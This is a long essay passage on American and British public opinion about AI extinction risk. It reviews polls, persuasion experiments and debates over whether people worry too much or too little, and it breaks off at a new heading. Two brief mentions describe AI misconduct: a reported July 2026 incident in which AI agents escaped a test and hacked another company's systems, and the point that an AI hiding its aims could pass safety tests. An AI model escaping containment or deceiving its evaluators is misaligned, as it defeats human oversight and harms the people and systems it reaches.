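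AI may have become a higher priority for the public. In a January 2026 survey of 8,559 people, the political research firm Blue Rose Research (2026) found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, but had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year.

### The same question since 2023

YouGov has asked the same question about AI ending the human race in several polls. Although the question is ambiguous, this repetition makes the polls the most useful American series on extinction.

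| Date | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 US adults | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 US adults | 43% |
| 27 November – 3 December 2024 | 1,110 US adults | 36% |
| March 2025 | US adults | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 US adult citizens | 43% |

The first figure comes from YouGov's original report, the second from YouGov (2023), the third from the trade publication MarketingProfs, and the last two from YouGov (2025).

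Concern fell by ten points between April 2023 and late 2024. AI systems improved a great deal over that period, and the researchers who answered AI Impacts' survey in December 2024 were, if anything, slightly more pessimistic than those who answered a year earlier. Americans may have got used to the warnings. They may also have reasoned that ChatGPT had been around for two years without causing a disaster, and lowered their estimates of the risk. A series of probability estimates over the same months would help distinguish between these explanations, but YouGov's series measures only concern.

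The six-point rise between March and June 2025 is barely larger than chance could produce in samples of about 1,100, but other negative answers also became more common. The share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 40% to 47%, and the share who were very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58% to 63%. However, the share of workers who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in their industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025. If a worsening general impression of AI had driven all these answers, as the simplest version of the affect heuristic suggests, fears about jobs should have grown too.

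In late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, a higher share than among other people. As with Field's experts, it is hard to tell whether knowledge made people concerned or concerned people read more about AI.

### Liberals and conservatives

Americans' concern about extinction depended much more on their politics in September 2026 than in 2023. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share who were concerned rose from 42% to 61% among liberals over that period and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives.

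A longer series shows a similar split over AI in general. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026) gives the share of people who are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Each party's figures include independents who lean towards it.

| More concerned than excited | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
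| Democrats | 31% | 46% | 46% | 51% | 56% |
| Republicans | 45% | 59% | 55% | 50% | 49% |
| All adults | 37% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |

The bottom row shows little change since 2023, but concern rose by ten points among Democrats and fell by ten among Republicans. Most of the change came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Concern among moderates in both parties didn't change significantly.

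Liberals and conservatives were almost equally concerned about extinction in 2023, but liberals' concern has since shifted by 19 points while conservatives' has hardly changed. This fits poorly with the idea that concern follows shared evidence. If everyone saw the same developments in AI and adjusted their estimates and their concern accordingly, the two groups should have moved in roughly the same direction.

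Concern may still track people's own estimates despite this divergence. Each liberal's concern could have risen in line with her estimate, and the question would then be why liberals raised their estimates and conservatives didn't. The two groups read different news and trust different people. They may also disagree about how well the government will handle AI. President Trump opposes slowing AI down. A liberal who distrusts him has some reason to think that companies will go unsupervised, making a catastrophe more likely, while a conservative who trusts him may find the same policy reassuring. A pollster could test this explanation by telling both groups to assume the same policy, as Kestin and Soares did with their audience at Harvard, and checking whether the gap between their estimates shrinks.

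Party loyalty could also shape people's overall impression of AI. If liberals have come to associate AI with politicians and billionaires they dislike, the affect heuristic predicts that they will expect more harm of every kind. Some of Pew Research Center's other results fit this. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 58% to 75%, while the share of Republicans went from 70% to 68%. Evidence that AI is replacing office workers has little to do with whether it might kill everyone, yet Democrats became more pessimistic about both and Republicans about neither. This is some evidence that party loyalty is involved, but it isn't conclusive, because someone who decides that AI is improving faster than she thought has good reason to expect both more job losses and more danger.

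Estimates may be less partisan than concern. In a September 2026 poll for the news organisation Politico, 72% of people who had voted for the left in the 2024 presidential election and 61% of those who had voted for the right saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). In each group, 17% thought it almost certain. The overall gap of 11 points is smaller than the 17-point gap between liberals and conservatives on YouGov's concern question. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a wider gap, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI "very serious". The polls grouped people differently and used different scales, so the comparison is only suggestive. If it holds up, some of the partisan divide is in what people feel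 or think important, not in what they expect to happen.

Travis M., writing for the website Clearer Thinking, reports that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on Americans' overall concern about AI in October 2025. This is consistent with surveys that show a partisan shift, because Democrats were overtaking Republicans in concern at about that time, and the two were only one point apart in Pew's 2025 survey.

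Unprompted questions can also create the appearance of political differences that don't exist. In Rethink Priorities' British survey, voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, were the most likely to mention AI as a cause of extinction, although the party's manifesto had not raised such concerns. They were also much less likely than others to mention climate change, so they may simply have had room to name another cause.

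### After the summer of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. In September, a researcher at Anthropic publicly quit over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI said AI development should slow down.

Pollsters asked about AI repeatedly over the following weeks. The table sorts their questions by what they measure.

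| Poll | Date (2026) and sample | Subject of the question | Measures | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico and Public First | 13–15 September, 2,064 US adults | Risk that AI will destroy humanity | Likelihood | 63% moderate or higher |
| CBS News and YouGov | 16–18 September, 2,051 US adults | Whether AI models will act on their own to harm people | Concern | Most worry about this |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September, 1,277 US adults | Whether AI's effect on society is positive or negative | General opinion | 39% negative |
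| The Economist and YouGov | 18–21 September, Americans | How serious the risks of AI are | Concern | "Very serious" for 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents, 29% of Republicans |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September, US adults | Future AI systems potentially threatening human survival | Concern | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Same poll | Whether AI will do more good or harm in day-to-day life | Likelihood of everyday harm | 53% more harm |
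| AP-NORC | Published in October, US adults | Importance of the government keeping AI under human control | Priority | About 80% extremely or very important |

Politico's poll measured how likely people thought it was that AI would destroy humanity, but some newspapers reported it as fear. In the poll, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one, which adds up to the reported 63%. The Express Tribune's headline, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), is accurate, but Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* is not, because a person can see a moderate risk without being afraid of it. It is also unclear what probability "moderate" stands for, since one person may use it for 5% and another for 40%.

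Wording probably explains much of the gap between the 73% who were concerned in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and the 43% in YouGov's survey the previous summer. Quinnipiac asked whether people were concerned that AI "could potentially threaten human survival", which is easier to agree with than YouGov's question about concern that AI *will* cause the end of the human race. Even among liberals, only 61% were concerned when YouGov asked its question that September. Mild wording also produced a high figure in Britain, where 75% of adults in a December YouGov survey were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity.

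People were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity than about autonomous AI agents doing so, even after a summer in which AI agents made the news for escaping a test. The split in the Quinnipiac poll was 52% to 33%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same order, and that views on these matters didn't closely follow party lines.

The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* describes the October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre. In the poll, 80% called human control of AI important, far more than the 6% of voters who had named AI a top issue in June. But respondents could call as many things important as they liked, and a similar share wanted the government to protect workers. One respondent, a Minnesota lorry driver named Ron Theusch, brought up the *Terminator* films and said he could do nothing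 to control where AI was going, but his main concern was that self-driving lorries would take his job.

On 10 September 2026, YouGov also asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was a "realistic or unrealistic prospect" (*Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human*, 2026). This question measures perceived likelihood only roughly, since someone who puts the chance at 2% could choose either answer. YouGov's article *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, from the same month, covers worry about AI's impact in general.

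### Comparisons that hold

Measuring whether the summer's events changed public opinion requires the same pollster to ask the same question before and after them. Quinnipiac did this with its question about everyday harm. In March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34% expected more good than harm (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). In September, the figures were almost unchanged, at 53% and 34%.

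However, this is weak evidence about extinction, because answers to the question can't reflect much of a change in p(doom) or in worry about it. Someone who has raised their estimate of catastrophe from 5% to 20% may still expect AI to help with their shopping and tax return next year. People who already expected more harm in March had no way to show that they had become more alarmed.

The Reuters/Ipsos question also meets the standard. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the series began in March. A three-point rise could be due to chance in samples of this size. It is also surprisingly small, given that 69% of respondents said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown. The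 news may have already affected opinion by August, after the July incident, or it may have been followed mainly by people who had long been negative about AI.

The partisan series are valid comparisons over longer periods, but they can't isolate the effect of the summer. YouGov's figures for liberals and conservatives come from 2023 and September 2026, and other causes could have contributed to changes between those dates. Pew's split certainly began before the July hack, because Democrats had already overtaken Republicans in the latest survey in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), which ran from 22 to 28 June.

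Other pairs of similar-looking figures measure different things. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 80% of Americans were concerned about AI in general. September's 73% refers to concern about human survival, so the two figures don't show a seven-point fall in concern. In early 2026, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. This result can't be added to YouGov's series on AI, because some respondents may have been thinking of nuclear weapons. The 27% of voters who thought extinction likely in June and the 63% of adults who saw at least a moderate risk in September don't show a rise either, because a person can see a moderate risk of something they think is unlikely.

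A similar problem affects polls on the speed of AI development. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held this view in February, and AP-NORC found that 64% did in October, after a summer of hacking incidents and warnings. These figures are hard to compare because 16% of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure, while the three answers in the AP-NORC poll left room for almost nobody to be undecided. If Pew's unsure respondents had chosen an answer in the same proportions as everyone else, its figure would have been 75%. The two polls therefore can't show whether opinion stayed the same over the summer or shifted towards thinking that the pace was acceptable.

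## Experiments that try to change estimates, worry or priorities

An experimenter can choose at random who reads an alarming article, so any later difference between readers and non-readers comes from the article or from chance. Polls from before and after the summer of 2026 can't show what changed people's minds, because everyone lived through the same events. Several researchers have run randomized experiments on AI risk, but most of these studies measured estimates or priorities and didn't ask whether participants felt afraid.

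### Headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the common complaint that warnings of extinction draw attention away from harms AI is already causing. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. One group read five headlines and opening lines about existential risks, another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in topic.

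Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be. The table shows how much the headlines about existential risks changed these ratings, compared with the control group. An asterisk marks effects that were still statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests.

| Rating (scale) | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
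|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

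The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of existential harm, but only by about 6% or 7% of the five-point scale. The headlines didn't consistently lower any rating of present harms, and in Study 1 they raised one, as the affect heuristic would predict.

The only result that supports the complaint is the drop of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. It didn't recur in the larger Study 3. Judging by its p-values, a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on any of the ten-point ratings of present harms is unlikely.

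Hoes and Gilardi describe their results in terms of "concern", but these ratings are estimates and judgements of severity. Even the capability question is ambiguous, because it asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a problem. Someone who thinks AI could wipe out humanity but never will might give a high answer. Study 2 also recorded people's feelings toward AI, but the article doesn't report whether the headlines changed them.

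Participants in Study 3 rated existential risks as less likely than present harms and about equally significant if they happened. Someone who gives misinformation 8 out of 10 for significance can't use the same scale to rate extinction as a thousand times worse, so the similar ratings don't necessarily show extreme scope insensitivity.

### Is worry finite?

The complaint about distraction is a version of the "finite pool of worry", the idea that more worry about one risk leaves less for others. The psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer proposed in 1991 that people have limited emotional resources for coping with losses, and Elke Weber later applied the idea to climate change. In one study she used as an example, Argentine farmers worried more about the climate and less about politics after a forecast of bad weather, although the political situation had not changed.

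Evidence from the COVID-19 pandemic, which gave everyone a large new worry, did not support the idea well. Darrick Evensen and colleagues compared British surveys from 2019 and 2020 and found little sign that people had become less concerned about climate change. Matthew Sisco, Weber and others later concluded that the pandemic had reduced attention to climate change but not worry about it.

Hoes and Gilardi's results are also evidence against a finite pool of worry, but weaker evidence than they seem. The theory predicts that worry about present harms will fall when worry about extinction rises. If the headlines raised people's estimates without raising their worry, the experiments didn't test that prediction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, cites the experiments as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful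 in a statement from the University of Zurich, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't automatically come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

Correlations between worries can't show whether people have a finite pool of worry either. In *Study Report*, by Travis M., 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 AI issues, from deepfakes to superintelligence. Every pair of concerns was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.48. Finite pools would also produce this pattern if some people's pools were larger than others'. Someone with a large pool would report high concern about every issue, even if each new worry displaced an old one.

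*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people treat AI as human, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's findings are evidence against distraction in individuals, but points out that warnings about extinction could still affect funding and what regulators attend to. Public budgets and space on newspaper front pages are more obviously limited than feelings.

### Arguments about extinction, and one about music

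AI Impacts tested written arguments instead of headlines. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that...* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans in 2024, 500 of whom took part in the main one. The polls measured how likely people thought it was that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, but not how worried they were. Each person estimated the probability, read one of eleven arguments, and then gave a second estimate.

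In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points, from 24%. In an earlier round, which listed counterarguments under each argument, three times as many people lowered their estimate as raised it.

One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. It was introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to making music. People rated it the third most compelling, but only two arguments, both real, did worse at raising estimates. The argument from expert opinion did worst, possibly because it included experts' estimate of around 5%, which a person who had just answered 20% could reasonably find reassuring.

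People evidently change their answers between two askings for reasons unrelated to what they read in between. Some were using a slider and may have forgotten where they had left it. If an experiment counts only increases, this noise will look like persuasion. The Existential Risk Observatory ran ten surveys of 50 people each, showing Americans and Dutch people news items and videos about AI risk. According to *Paper Summary*, the Observatory compared participants' estimates before and after, counting any increase as an effect and any decrease as no effect. By that rule, an argument that moved 20% of people up and 20% down would be counted as effective for 20% of them.

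AI experts' views seem to be at least as hard to change. Field randomly gave each expert in his survey one of four readings, and had them rate nine statements about AI safety, covering beliefs and priorities, before and after. The readings included an excerpt by Stuart Russell on alignment, a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and, as a baseline, a WIRED article that didn't mention existential risk. Agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated fell slightly, but none of the readings had a clear effect. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 per reading, so Field could easily have missed a moderate effect.

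Longer reading can change people's general opinion of AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic and other severe risks. Afterwards, participants had a much more negative view of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. The results were inconclusive for participants' views on whether humans could lose control of AI, which are closer to a belief about catastrophe. The questions about control and testing differed before and after the reading, which could explain part of any change. In the main experiment, another 718 people read neutral articles, and describing AI systems in human terms made little difference. If vividness changes feelings, writing that a model "thinks" probably isn't vivid enough to do so.

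### An evening at Harvard

Kestin and Soares got larger changes from a live event. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

Among the 89 people whose answers the researchers could match, the median estimate of existential risk rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people chose the same answer both times. The median exaggerates the change, as it does in AI Impacts' latest survey. People chose from ranges, so the median could only move from one range's midpoint to another, and it rose to 70% because more than half of the audience ended up above 60%.

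Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. That is far more lopsided than the 20% and 15% in AI Impacts' poll, so random noise is a poor explanation. Without a control group, though, we can't tell how much of the movement came from the arguments. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have spent an hour listening to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. They take the rise in confidence among people who raised their estimates as a sign of real changes of mind, but someone who wanted to please the speaker could have reported higher confidence too.

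The audience was also very unusual. They had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title, and their median estimate before Soares spoke was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023. About 180 people attended, so the matched results leave out about half of them. If people who found the talk unconvincing were less likely to fill in the second survey, the matched results would overstate the average change.

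Soares wrote the book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, gave the talk, and runs an institute that campaigns on this risk. He also co-wrote the paper that measured how persuasive he was, and his co-author moderated the conversation. The figures may still be right, and the paper acknowledges most of these limitations, but a study by an outside team with a control group would be more convincing.

Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Among people who said they had previously heard a little about it, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. We would expect this pattern if the arguments themselves caused the change, since the experts had already heard them. But respondents reported their prior knowledge only after the event, and those who had just changed their minds may have concluded that they hadn't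 known much before.

The share who strongly agreed that extinction risk should be a global priority also rose, from 73% to 85%. It is unknown whether any participants were frightened afterward.

### Which message would make people act?

Campaigners care more about whether people act than about whether their estimates change. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages would move people to act. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition. The study therefore measured stated intention to act, which is closer to a priority than to an estimate or a feeling.

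Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, and existential risk ranked last, behind inequality and mental health. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth and so can't see how quickly AI might become dangerous, and they struggle to engage with anything unconnected to their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that they infer these explanations from research on other subjects and don't test them.

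The paper's own results fit the first explanation, avoidance of death, badly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction presumably remind people of death, yet they did better than messages about inequality, which need not do so. In focus groups, people discussing the dangers to children kept returning to two teenagers who had died by suicide after using chatbots. The paper also credits *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, with changing public opinion. It explains this exception by saying that many viewers could still remember the Second World War, but that explanation relies entirely on personal experience, not on avoidance of death.

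Personal relevance fits the success of messages about jobs and children. It fits the other results less well, because mental health affects most families, yet messages about it scored lower than those about weapons of mass destruction. One unusual message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, lowered the mental health score. Misjudging exponential growth would make people think a catastrophe is less likely or further off, but nobody asked them about likelihood or timing.

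That omission matters because the existential messages could have failed for quite different reasons, including some that involve no special psychological barrier. Someone who thinks extinction from AI is nearly impossible has no reason to sign a petition about it. Another person who thinks the chance is 20%, and is frightened, might still choose a message about jobs because they can picture a law that would protect theirs.

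The test also ranks messages only against one another. One message would rank last even if all 18 moved people to act, so the ranking doesn't justify the paper's description of existential messages as "ineffective". Testing that claim would require a group who saw no message and a count of how many people in each group actually signed something.

### Fear and likelihood in the same experiment

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, by Johanna, describes an experiment for a master's dissertation at Oxford that came closer to measuring both worry and estimated probability. Each of 1,200 Americans read a frightening article about AI catastrophe, a hopeful one, one that moved from fear to hope, or no article. Those who read an article then reported the emotions they had felt while reading it. Everyone rated how high the risk was, from 1 to 7, and how likely a catastrophe was within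 5 and 10 years.

The frightening article raised both the rating of existential risk and its estimated likelihood the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. In the control group, 2% of people gave existential risk the highest rating, compared with 9% of those who read the frightening article. Johanna's analysis suggests that fear was the main reason for the increase, although readers also found that article less credible, which limited its effect.

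If that is right, fear changed people's estimates, as it did in the experiment on terrorism after 11 September. But people reported their fear and their estimates in the same sitting, so they could equally have become afraid because the article had convinced them of the risk. The articles also contained different information. The hopeful one described promising efforts to reduce the risk, which was a good reason to give a lower estimate even for a reader who felt no emotion.

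Fear alone did not explain people's policy opinions. Support for regulating AI was highest after the hopeful article, though not significantly higher than after the others. Support for a six-month pause in development was highest after the frightening article. Johanna warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. The study also measured the fear people felt during a few minutes of reading, which differs from worry that returns week after week, and it did not follow up with participants.

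### A direct test of the lag

Testing for a lag requires going back to the same people to see whether their feelings catch up. A suitable experiment would start by asking several thousand people for their estimate and their worry, and wait a week or so, to make it harder for them to remember their answers. It would then assign them at random to one of four texts:

- a dry argument that AI catastrophe is more likely than most people think
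- a vivid story about such a catastrophe, with no evidence about how likely it is
- the argument and the story together
- an article about AI and music

The questions about worry and estimated probability should concern the same event, such as human extinction caused by AI before 2100. Surveys still often fail to separate the two. PsyPost's *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* describes a study that measured "p(doom)" with statements such as "I worry that AI is very bad", which contain no probability. Participants should rate their worry from 0 to 100, so that fewer start at the maximum, and later surveys should also ask how often they worried about AI in the past week. Half the participants should answer the worry question first. A question about priorities and a chance to donate part of their payment would show whether either measure predicts what people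 do.

The researchers would repeat the questions right after the reading, then a week, a month and three months later. If the dry argument raises people's estimates compared with the article about music, and the increase lasts, the theories make different predictions about worry.

| Explanation | Worry straight after the argument | Worry three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Worry tracks the estimate | Higher | Higher |
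| Feelings lag behind beliefs | Unchanged | Higher |
| People neglect probability | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| People get used to the danger | Higher | Back to normal |

The vivid story would test the opposite direction. If it raises worry at once and estimates later, feelings are pulling beliefs along.

The hardest part would be finding an argument that raises people's estimates enough. If the average rises by 1.3 points, as in AI Impacts' poll, the change will be too small to test whether worry rises with it. The researchers could test many arguments beforehand and recruit people who know little about the subject, since newcomers' views changed most at Harvard. They would have to compare everyone who received the argument with everyone who didn't. Comparing only people whose estimates rose with the control group could mislead them, because people who are easily persuaded may also be easily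 frightened.

Detecting small effects also requires large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, a study needs roughly 15.7/*d*² people in each. For a difference of 0.1, that is about 1,570 per group, or 6,280 across four groups. If 30% of people dropped out, the researchers would have to recruit about 9,000, which is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited across their three studies. Because taking these arguments to heart has made at least a few people ill, the researchers should also let participants stop at any time and offer support to those who become distressed.

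Three months may be too short for feelings to catch up by themselves, in which case a lag would look the same as neglect. To help tell the two apart, everyone could watch the same short, realistic film about an AI takeover at the end of the final survey and then rate their worry again. If the dry argument gave its readers a belief that would worry them once they had something to picture, the film should raise their worry more than it does for the people who read about music.

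## Whether worry that departs from the probability is a mistake

An experiment could show that people worry about AI just as much whether the estimated probability of catastrophe is 2% or 20%, but not how much they ought to worry. Some writers think people worry far too much about an AI catastrophe and others think far too little, but both groups blame human psychology and often cite the same research.

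### Too much worry or too little

The over-worry argument runs as follows:

1. Stories about machines wiping out humanity are vivid and frighten people.
2. Frightened people pay little attention to how likely a danger is.
3. An AI catastrophe is very unlikely.
4. People are therefore too worried about it.

The under-worry argument reaches the opposite conclusion:

1. An AI catastrophe has no precedent, and people can picture one only as science fiction.
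2. People don't act against dangers they don't feel.
3. An AI catastrophe is not very unlikely.
4. People are therefore not worried enough about it.

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a version of the over-worry argument in a Globe and Mail essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*. He says people are bad at judging small probabilities and imagine scenarios instead. Two scenarios that are equally easy to imagine may then seem equally likely, so a science-fiction plot can worry people as much as a real hazard. The mistake would be in people's estimates rather than in how they respond to them, so this isn't quite probability neglect.

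Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, compare AI to the Siberian tiger. The public cares far more about the tiger than about the sandy blind mole-rat, which is also endangered. Agar and Vilaça think Skynet, the AI that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films, has a similar charisma, so people may worry too much about superhuman AI and too little about climate change.

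In his TED talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris (2016) argued that people worry too little about AI. He said that if he convinced his audience that their grandchildren would probably live through a global famine, they wouldn't think, "Interesting. I like this TED Talk," whereas they find death by science fiction fun. He complained that people, himself included, can't summon an appropriate emotional response to the danger.

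In a 2008 book chapter, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, Yudkowsky writes that people who would be horrified to hear that their child had cancer will discuss the extinction of humanity "with perfect calm", though he calls this an anecdotal observation. He suggests that one reason is that nobody remembers a human extinction, so people may underestimate the chance of one. Similarly, people who live on flood plains tend to treat the floods they remember as the worst that could happen.

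Both sides rely on doubtful psychological premises. Laboratory evidence that fear makes people ignore odds is weak, and most Americans told pollsters in 2023 that they worried little about AI, which is evidence against the view that films have terrified them. The claim that people don't act without feeling has clear exceptions. Harris gave his talk without feeling the danger, and Hinton was in much the same state when he left Google.

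The effect of fear on behavior is also unclear. Pinker cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Among people who thought their way of life would probably end within a century, most agreed that the world's grim future meant they had to focus on looking after themselves and those they love. But that may be because selfish people are more pessimistic. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* reports the opposite reaction in its own writer, whose efforts to protect the future were motivated more by fear about it than by anything else.

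### The missing premise about the odds

Even if the over-worry argument is right about psychology, and films have doubled everyone's worry about AI, it doesn't follow that people are too worried. Someone who should have been very worried but was hardly worried could double her worry and still worry too little.

Quillette's *Irrational AI-nxiety* (2017) compares fear of AI to the sweaty palms people get on the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon, and explains both as leftovers from a past without "safe glass catwalks or benign AIs". But we can call the visitor's fear irrational only because we know the glass will hold, whereas the dispute over AI is about whether it will be benign.

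Agar and Vilaça say that deciding how much worry AI deserves would require judging how likely a hostile superhuman AI is and how soon it might arrive, but they write, "We offer no such analysis here." They say that today's language models are very unlikely to find nuclear launch codes on Reddit or Wikipedia, though this addresses only one route to catastrophe.

Pinker and Yudkowsky disagree about AI but agree that psychology can't settle the matter. Pinker concedes that people's emotions are irrelevant if the risks are real. Yudkowsky tells readers to refute an opponent's factual errors before accusing him of psychological ones, and asks why the psychology would matter if there were none.

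Each side therefore needs separate reasons for its view of the odds. Pinker argues that fear of a power-hungry AI confuses intelligence with a desire to dominate, which evolution gave humans but designers needn't give machines. He also doubts that people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would be foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. Critics usually answer his first point by arguing that an AI could seek power because power helps with almost any goal. His second point depends on tests revealing how an AI will behave once it has power, but an AI that hid its aims could pass them.

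In *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), Pinker added that most AI researchers dismissed the threat. That claim is harder to defend now, because about half of the researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey gave extinction or something similarly bad a chance of at least 10%.

Others also defend the premise that the odds are low. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* calls extinction from a rogue AI extremely unlikely, partly because the system would face many physical limits and researchers would have several chances to intervene. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, supports the premise by listing predicted catastrophes that never happened, including mass famine and the exhaustion of oil.

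Lists of this kind are poor evidence about extinction, because nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of it. The other examples also need checking. CSIS includes a 2019 warning that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions of people, and notes that COVID-19 killed 7 million, but that figure counts only reported deaths. The World Health Organization estimated almost 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the warning was not far wrong.

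Harris bases his case on three assumptions: that intelligence is information processing in physical systems, that people will keep improving their machines, and that humans are nowhere near the peak of intelligence. Even if all three are true, they show only that machines will eventually surpass us. Harris gets from there to catastrophe by comparing us to ants, which people destroy without malice to put up a building. The comparison shows how a catastrophe could happen, but not whether the chance is 1% or 90%.

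### Biases that push both ways

*Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Davies and Roy-Stang, 2025) reviews biases that might affect how people think about advanced AI. Several could push the same person in either direction.

| Tendency | AI seems too dangerous after | AI seems too safe after |
|---|---|---|
| Judging by what comes to mind easily | A film about killer robots | A lifetime without an extinction to remember |
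| Believing what one hears repeatedly | Constant doomsday headlines | Constant assurances from AI companies |
| Seeing patterns in chance events | A coincidental series of accidents | A lucky run of good results |

People also misjudge combinations of events. Someone who draws a marble seven times from a bag in which 90% are red, replacing it each time, has a 48% chance of drawing red every time. If 10% are red, she has a 52% chance of drawing red at least once. In an experiment that Davies and Roy-Stang describe, people consistently bet on drawing red every time, the less likely outcome.

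This finding could support either side. If an AI catastrophe requires a chain of things to go wrong, as in Carlsmith's 2021 report, people will tend to overestimate its probability. Yudkowsky points out that extinction could come from any one of many causes, in which case people will tend to underestimate its probability. A person has to decide which description fits AI better before correcting for the bias, and that is a question about AI rather than psychology.

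Other tendencies mostly make people react too little. One is the bystander effect, in which people are less likely to act in an emergency when others are present. Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which smoke came under the door of a room. Of the people who were alone, 75% reported it. Only 10% did when they were with two people who were secretly working for the researchers and ignored the smoke. People may similarly stay calm about AI because everyone around them looks calm.

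Motives can also push people toward worry or away from it. *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk* says that a career in computing already offered wealth, fun, respect and power, so the only thing left to wish for was cosmic significance, which existential risk offered. Bengio described the opposite temptation, to dismiss the danger.

Davies and Roy-Stang don't measure how strong any of these biases is when people think about AI, but they suggest experiments that might. Until somebody runs them, we can't tell which way the biases push overall. Yudkowsky warns that people who learn about biases and then look for them only in their opponents respond to evidence more slowly than if they had never heard of biases.

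### Are the probabilities any good?

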